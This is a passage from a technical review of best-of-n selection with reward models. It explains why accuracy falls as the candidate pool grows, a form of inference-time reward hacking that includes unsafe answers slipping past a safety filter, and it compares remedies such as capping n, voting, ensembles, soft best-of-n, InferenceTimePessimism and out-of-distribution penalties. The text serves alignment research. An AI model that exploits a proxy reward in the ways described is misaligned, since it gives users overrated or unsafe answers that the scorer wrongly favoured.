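It is much less certain how often the fall occurs in open-ended chat, because the result depends on the judge, which in recent studies is usually another model. Huang and colleagues ran a small test on 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4o mini to compare the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same generator. Judging was costly, so they repeated the selection five times per question instead of 50. The broad trends resembled those in mathematics, but the results were too noisy to distinguish best-of-n from the alternative method.

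*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides a more informative comparison. It studied a common arrangement in which a safety filter first removes unacceptable answers and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. The prompts were meant to provoke unsafe answers, and each had 256 candidate answers. A separate classifier judged whether the selected answer was safe, and GPT-5 mini rated its overall quality, penalizing unsafe or unresponsive answers.

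Wachi and colleagues found that with an older reward model, a larger pool raised the proxy score but lowered the judged quality, and unsafe answers that had passed the filter were selected more often. They then switched to a newer Skywork reward model, keeping the same answers, filter and safety labels. The trend reversed, and unsafe selections became rarer as the pool grew, so the difference must have come from how the reward model ranked the answers. This agrees with the results in mathematics, but the prompts were adversarial and the judges were themselves models, so the result is weak evidence about everyday conversation.

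Whether best-of-n is optimal also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal by win rate under minimal conditions on the generator and the reward model. Win rate is how often a judge prefers the selected answer to an alternative. Earlier theory, including that of Huang and colleagues, had found best-of-n suboptimal by average true score.

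A win rate counts a narrow loss and a large one equally. If selection raises the scores of 70% of answers by one point and lowers the other 30% by five, the win rate is 70%, but the average score falls by 0.8 points. The same pool size can therefore look beneficial in a chat study that reports win rates and harmful in one that reports average scores. "Properly tuned" also includes the choice of n, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a larger pool is always safe.

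### What is known about leading laboratories

The clearest public evidence that best-of-n is used at large scale concerns training. Huang and colleagues write that frontier developers widely use best-of-n and similar methods in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they cite technical reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. A developer can generate several answers, keep the highest-scoring ones and train the model on them. An overrated answer then does more lasting damage than it would in a single conversation, because the model learns to write similar answers.

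Much less is clear about the answers that users receive. Research papers often describe sampling and ranking with a reward model as standard practice, but that doesn't show which commercial assistants do it, how many candidates they draw or what kind of scorer they use. None of the studies described here includes a best-of-n curve for a leading laboratory's current model and the laboratory's internal reward model.

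The public results are hard to extend to leading laboratories' systems. Most of the generators tested have between 2B and 9B parameters, and even the commercial ones date from 2024. Leading laboratories presumably have better reward models, which should delay a fall. But their generators are also far stronger, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of the mistakes that strong generators make.

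## Which selection rules delay or prevent the fall, and what do they cost?

The simplest way to avoid the fall is to draw fewer candidates. Developers who want a large pool can change how they pick from it, by counting votes, combining several reward models, choosing partly at random or penalizing unusual answers. Most of these rules have a setting for how strongly they select, and tuning it usually requires answers labeled for quality. The same labels are enough to find the best n for ordinary best-of-n, so a new rule should be compared with best-of-n at that n as well as at an n that is too large.

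### Stopping early

In their audit of 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. They applied a cap only where the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average, and otherwise kept n at 32.

The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations (interval 0.2 to 1.7). In the six combinations with bad top-ranked answers, the average gain was 9.2 points. Those six account for almost all of the overall gain, since 9.2 × 6/65 is 0.85.

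About 82% of the gain in the flagged group came from the four combinations where the best n was 1, which means not using the reward model.

A cap reduces computation at answer time, but setting it requires labeled answers. Each half of the audit had about 250 prompts per task, with 32 checked answers to each. Such labels are easy to produce when a program can check the answers, but expensive when people have to judge them. The cap also applies only to the generator, reward model and task used to choose it. Because performance tends to peak sooner on easy problems than on hard ones, a single cap is a compromise between them.

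### Voting

Majority voting and weighted best-of-n need no labels and no extra computation. Cobbe and colleagues found that in large pools, voting among the top-ranked solutions beat choosing the highest-scoring one. Voting helps because an overrated solution rarely shares its answer with many others.

If a share p of the generator's solutions reach an answer, with an average score of s, that answer's total score in a pool of n solutions is about n × p × s. As the pool grows, weighted best-of-n converges on the answer with the largest p × s. In an invented example, 30% of solutions reach the correct answer, with an average score of 0.6, and 40% reach a common wrong answer, with an average of 0.3. A further 0.5% reach a rare wrong answer and score 0.99, higher than any other solution.

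Multiplying each answer's frequency by its average reward-model score gives 0.18 for the correct answer, 0.12 for the common wrong answer and 0.005 for the rare wrong answer, so weighted best-of-n returns the correct answer in a large pool. Majority voting returns the common wrong answer. Best-of-n returns the rare wrong answer whenever the pool contains it, which happens 99% of the time with 1,000 candidates.

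Weighted best-of-n does not protect against common wrong answers. If only 10% of the solutions were correct, with an average score of 0.8, the product for the correct answer would be 0.08 and the common wrong answer would be selected. Accuracy on that problem would fall from 10% with one candidate to near zero with many. Majority voting has the same weakness whenever some wrong answer is more common than the right one. Voting can therefore also make accuracy fall on hard problems, although accuracy there is low to begin with.

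### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining them. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The experiments used a setup based on that of Gao and colleagues, both with and without 25% of the labels flipped. The paper reports that the cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%.

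The benefit of an ensemble depends on its members making different mistakes. Suppose three reward models each overrate one answer in 100. If their errors are independent, all three overrate the same answer only once in a million, so giving each answer the lowest of its three scores corrects nearly all the overrating. If they share a third of their errors, all three still overrate about one answer in 300, and a pool of several hundred candidates will usually contain an answer they all overrate.

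*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. The ensembles generalized better than a single reward model, and those whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar mistakes on some kinds of answer.

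*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this limit mathematically. A growing ensemble approaches the true score if its members are unbiased, but approaches a biased average if they share a bias. Adding members therefore cannot correct a shared preference for, say, polished but wrong programs.

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score each answer as a single model. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately, but training them this way takes far more computation than only repeating the fine-tuning. Ranking answers by the lowest score any member gives them can also reject a good answer because one member scores it too low.

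### Choosing partly at random

Soft best-of-n draws one of the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate i has proxy score rᵢ, its probability of being chosen is

exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ).

Every candidate is equally likely to be chosen when λ = 0, and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. For a fixed λ and scores between 0 and 1, the best-scoring candidate is at most e^λ times as likely to be chosen as the worst, however large the pool. Adding candidates therefore eventually stops making selection stronger.

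In the worked example at the start, best-of-5 picks a wrong answer. Soft best-of-n, applied to the same five candidates, picks a correct one 40% of the time with λ = 0, 50% with λ = 2.5 and 29% with λ = 10. Its best result equals that of ordinary best-of-n with a pool of two, so softening the choice achieves no more here than using a smaller pool.

Gui and colleagues found much the same in their audit. They applied soft best-of-n to the ranks of all 32 answers and chose λ on half of the prompts. Accuracy rose by 0.68 points over all combinations and 9.16 points in the six flagged ones, compared with 0.85 and 9.24 for the cap. The similar gains in the flagged combinations are unsurprising, because λ = 0 and a cap of one both pick an answer at random. The figures also imply that soft best-of-n lost about 0.2 points on average in the other 59 combinations, where the top-ranked answers were mostly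 sound.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

In very large pools, soft best-of-n approaches the distribution that gives the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence from the generator. However, its two settings, n and λ, can be hard to choose together. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates.

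The average pool therefore has μ + 1 candidates, and the selected answer's quantile u has density

(μu + 1)e^(μ(u − 1)).

If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, as they are once ranks replace them, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution with the same average proxy score. That distribution is ideal only with respect to the proxy score, so the true score can still rise and then fall as μ grows. Best-of-Poisson therefore offers no protection without a well-chosen μ.

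HedgeTune is a method for choosing the setting of any of these three rules. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the point where the average true score stops rising. For best-of-n, the slope of the true score with respect to n is the average, over selected answers, of

true score × (1/n + ln u).

The average of ln u is −1/n, so the slope is the covariance between true score and ln u among winning answers. This covariance is zero at the turnover point, where higher-ranked winners are on average no better than lower-ranked ones.

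This search is reliable if the true score has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that guarantees at most one turn for any bounded true score, but the guarantee requires a calibration curve that also turns at most once. The curve Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰ turns twice, and accuracy under best-of-n rises to 53% at three candidates, falls to 31% at about 50 and climbs back toward 50%. An average over many problems can also have several peaks, so computing the whole curve is safer than stopping at the first flat point.

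HedgeTune needs the same kind of labeled data as a cap. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block argue that the approach improves little on ordinary best-of-n, which already keeps KL divergence small unless the pool of candidates is very large.

### A stricter limit on rare answers

Huang and colleagues replace KL divergence with a penalty that reacts more strongly when selection makes a rare answer much more likely. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the distribution p that maximizes

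average proxy score − β × D(p),

where D(p) is the χ² divergence. It equals half the average of (p(y)/π(y) − 1)² over the generator's answers, and π(y) is the generator's probability of answer y. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by the weight

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − c)/β}.

Here r̂(y) is the proxy score, and c is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1. The rule never chooses answers that score below c. Above c, the weight grows linearly with the score, whereas in soft best-of-n it grows exponentially.

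The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate N answers and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff c at which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Go through the answers in random order, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the largest weight that any answer could have.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If none is accepted, return one extra answer drawn from the generator.

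In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same answers for steps 2 and 3 and fell back on best-of-n if no answer was accepted.

With β = 0.3, the cutoff for the five candidates in the worked example is 0.31. The rule selects them with probabilities of 41%, 33%, 26%, 0% and 0%, so it selects a correct answer 59% of the time. It does better here than soft best-of-n at any λ because it excludes the two low-scoring wrong answers.

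The maximum weight limits how much selection can favor an overrated answer. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at least β, selection makes no answer more than 1/β times as likely as before. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000, the chance of returning an overrated answer is at most about 1%, however large the pool. Best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time if overrated answers had the highest scores.

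The formal guarantee depends on how hard the desired answers are to find. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y from π*, where π is the generator and π* is a better model that serves as the target. They call C coverage, but it is different from the share of problems with a correct candidate. If the generator is right 10% of the time and the target gives only the generator's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 10. The guarantee also depends on the reward model's accuracy, measured by ε², its average squared error on the generator's answers.

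No method can guarantee a shortfall from the target smaller than about √(Cε²). InferenceTimePessimism achieves this bound if β is about √(ε²/C) and N is large enough. Best-of-n with the best choice of n guarantees only about (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms and constants. If Cε² is 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.03 and 0.10. The best-of-n bound gets worse as n increases past its best value, while the InferenceTimePessimism bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Its accuracy can still decline somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

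Mathematics with an answer key is an exception. When every answer is either right or wrong and the target always gives a right one, the generator underrepresents all the target's answers by the same factor. Tuned best-of-n then also comes close to the square-root bound, so the theory predicts little advantage over it on the benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used.

The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator. The first number in each cell is for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, and the number in parentheses is for best-of-8,192.

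| Test | OpenAssistant | Gemma-based | Llama-based | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9% (−5.6%) | +5.6% (+4.1%) | +12.0% (+12.1%) | +12.4% (+13.1%) |
| MMLU mathematics and chemistry | −0.7% (−5.6%) | +14.3% (+7.6%) | +24.5% (+25.4%) | +21.1% (+16.2%) |
| MATH | +3.4% (+3.3%) | +18.4% (+15.4%) | +41.5% (+41.7%) | +26.7% (+21.7%) |

InferenceTimePessimism is ahead in eight of the twelve comparisons and never trails by more than one percentage point. But the margins of error overlap in all but one, GSM8K with the OpenAssistant model, where the method only brings accuracy back to about the level of a single answer. The comparisons also favor the method because they use the best value of β but keep n at 8,192, even though a developer with labels to choose β could have used them to choose n.

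### A defense of best-of-n

Sriraman and Block view best-of-n more favorably, partly because they judge it by its win rate against ordinary answers from the generator instead of by average true score. They also judge the reward model by pairwise error instead of squared error. Pairwise error is roughly how often the reward model and the true measure rank two ordinary answers differently. Like best-of-n, it depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block add that people usually compare answers instead of scoring them, so a chat answer may not have a meaningful numerical true score.

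When the pairwise error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n achieves the best win rate that any method can guarantee. InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse by this measure, partly because its weights depend on the size of the score differences. For example, if a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51, the weights at β = 0.1 range only from about 0.95 to 1.05. InferenceTimePessimism then chooses almost at random, while best-of-n still finds the best answer in the pool.

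Both theories predict that too large an n can do harm, but they differ on whether a better rule could beat best-of-n with the optimal n. When answers are only right or wrong, the two measures of success are equivalent, and both theories imply that tuned best-of-n is about as good as possible. The difference matters mainly for chat and writing, where one answer can be slightly or much better than another.

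Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that keeps the optimal win rate and provably doesn't decline as the pool grows. It penalizes any probability that selection gives an answer beyond M times the generator's own probability for that answer. If no answer may exceed that limit, picking at random from the top 1/M of the ranking gives the highest average proxy score.

In the earlier example, where only the top 1% of scores were misleading, best-of-n was right 66% of the time at its peak and 24% with 256 candidates. A random pick from the top quarter of a large pool is right 68% of the time, because only one in 25 of those answers comes from the misleading group. Making the pool larger doesn't change this. The limit M still has to suit the reward model, since a random pick from the top 1% would be right only 20% of the time.

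### Penalizing unusual answers

The rules so far treat all high scores alike, but Yu, Wu and Block try to identify which ones to distrust. Their method, called caution, lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the generator's usual output, on the assumption that a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

They take the internal activations at one layer of the reward model and train a small network to predict them from the question and answer. The training data are the generator's ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions, without any labels of correctness. The prediction error is small on familiar answers and larger on unusual ones. Selection then uses

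proxy score − λ × squared prediction error.

The next table compares three ways of selecting from up to 512 answers generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with all 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
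| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points. It also raised the peak by 3.3 points, which a cap on n could not have done. In the paper's table, accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak with the penalty, compared with 7.7 points without it, although the paper describes the improvement with n as monotonic.

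On MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by that score cut accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%, so the highest scores must have gone disproportionately to answers that the grader marked wrong. A meaningless score could also have made the penalty less effective by diluting it, but selecting by such a score would have left accuracy the same at every n. On a task like BIG-Bench Hard, a developer should stop using the score, not just correct it.

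The reward model's internal activations were more useful than its final score. Yu, Wu and Block also tried a penalty based on predicting the output of a randomly initialized network, an older technique for detecting unfamiliar data. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, selecting by that penalty alone gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the penalty based on the reward model's activations. A reward model can apparently represent what a normal solution looks like even where its scores are misleading.

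Formatting may also explain part of the gain. The training answers usually put the result on the required final line, so the penalty favors answers that do the same. In the earlier laundry example, the penalty moved the wrong, badly formatted solution from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On the other problem, it moved the correct, well-formatted solution from 976th to first. If missing final lines caused much of the original fall, a simple format check might have recovered some of the same accuracy.

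Caution needs one small training run and two extra network passes per answer, which can run in parallel with the scoring. A full-sized predictor network had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones but gave lower answer accuracy, because it also learned to predict unusual answers well. With small penalties, most of the fall remained on GSM8K, so a developer would want some labeled answers to set the penalty strength λ.

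Yu, Wu and Block prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model where the reward model is right about familiar features and unfamiliar features don't affect quality. That assumption rules out the main danger, which is penalizing an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good. The experiments don't test this well either, because they rely mostly on an old and fairly weak reward model. With a strong one, caution's penalty might discard the rare solutions that make a large pool worthwhile.

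### Adapting to the spread of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to how crowded the scores are near the top. Its weights range from the exponential curve of soft best-of-n to the straight line of InferenceTimePessimism. To span this range, it uses Tsallis divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL and χ².

Hsu and colleagues scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of answers scoring within d of the maximum is about d^(1/κ). They estimate κ from the scores alone with the Hill estimator, a standard statistical tool. If κ is 0.5, 1% of the answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, and if κ is 2, 32% do. When many answers score near the maximum, which they call the heavy-tailed case, they select more cautiously. When few do, they stay closer to best-of-n, because a cautious rule would rarely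 find those few answers.

Gui and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" differently, to mean that extreme errors are common. How crowded the scores are does not determine whether the top ones are right. For example, squaring every answer's distance from the maximum score would double κ and make Best-of-Tails more cautious, but the ranking would not change, so best-of-n would return the same answers. In Gui and colleagues' audit, a different statistic based only on the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a cap would help.

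Hsu and colleagues report that adjusting the selection rule for each prompt gives better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, for a range of generators and reward models. The main advantage of this adjustment is that it needs no labels and hardly any computation. Its weakness is that the only evidence about how far to trust the reward model's scores comes from the reward model itself, even when those scores are misleading.

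### Relying less on scores during search

A rule that changes only the final choice can't recover a path that beam search has dropped. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang tried two ways of relying less on the value model during search. The first is the random choice of partial solutions described earlier, which works like soft best-of-n at each step, with a temperature that sets the randomness. In the second, the generator finishes every partial solution once, and the search uses the value model's score for the finished solution.

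The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the search kept at least one path that could lead to the correct answer. The generator was DeepSeekMath, and the search kept eight of 64 candidates at each step.

| Change to the search | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out of training | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
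| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Finished-solution score, half weight | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished-solution score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

Random choice requires no extra computation and helped more, particularly on difficult or unfamiliar problems. Finishing every candidate multiplies the generated text by about 5.5 for a ten-step solution. Finishing candidates worked best when the search ignored the value model's score for the unfinished solution, which suggests that those early scores were the weaker part of the guidance.

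Both changes make the search more likely to keep a workable path, but they may not improve final accuracy. Random choice tends to keep a more varied set of paths, which is more likely to include at least one workable path. The system must still pick one finished solution, and that choice could be harder if the search keeps more poor paths. Yu, Li and Wang present the two methods as preliminary.

### Comparing the remedies

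The costs differ most in the labels a rule needs and in what it gives up when the reward model is already good.

| Rule | Labels of true quality | Extra computation | With a good reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Needed to choose the cap | None; smaller pools save some | Almost no loss in the audit, which kept n at 32 unless the top answers were bad |
| Weighted best-of-n | None | None | Little or no loss in mathematics; rarely usable in chat |
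| Ensemble | None beyond the training comparisons | Several reward models to train and run | Taking the lowest score can reject good answers |
| Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson | Needed to set the strength | Almost none | About 0.2 points lost with soft best-of-n in the audit |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Needed to set β | Almost none | At most 0.9 points of relative gain lost with Phi-3-Mini |
| Caution | None for the predictor; useful for setting λ | One small network to train, two passes per answer | Not known; could reject unusually good answers |
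| Best-of-Tails | None to adapt to each prompt | Almost none | Stays close to best-of-n only if high scores are sparse |
| Random choice in beam search | None, apart from choosing a temperature | None | Final accuracy not known |

For mathematics, weighted best-of-n is the natural default because it needs no tuning and a few overrated solutions can't easily change its answer. For code and chat, where answers seldom match, a developer with labels can start by measuring the best-of-n curve and capping n. Soft best-of-n did no better than a cap in the audit, and InferenceTimePessimism has not shown a clear advantage over well-tuned best-of-n. Caution beat the best point on the ordinary curve by 3.3 points on GSM8K, but with a reward model that a developer could probably replace with a better one.
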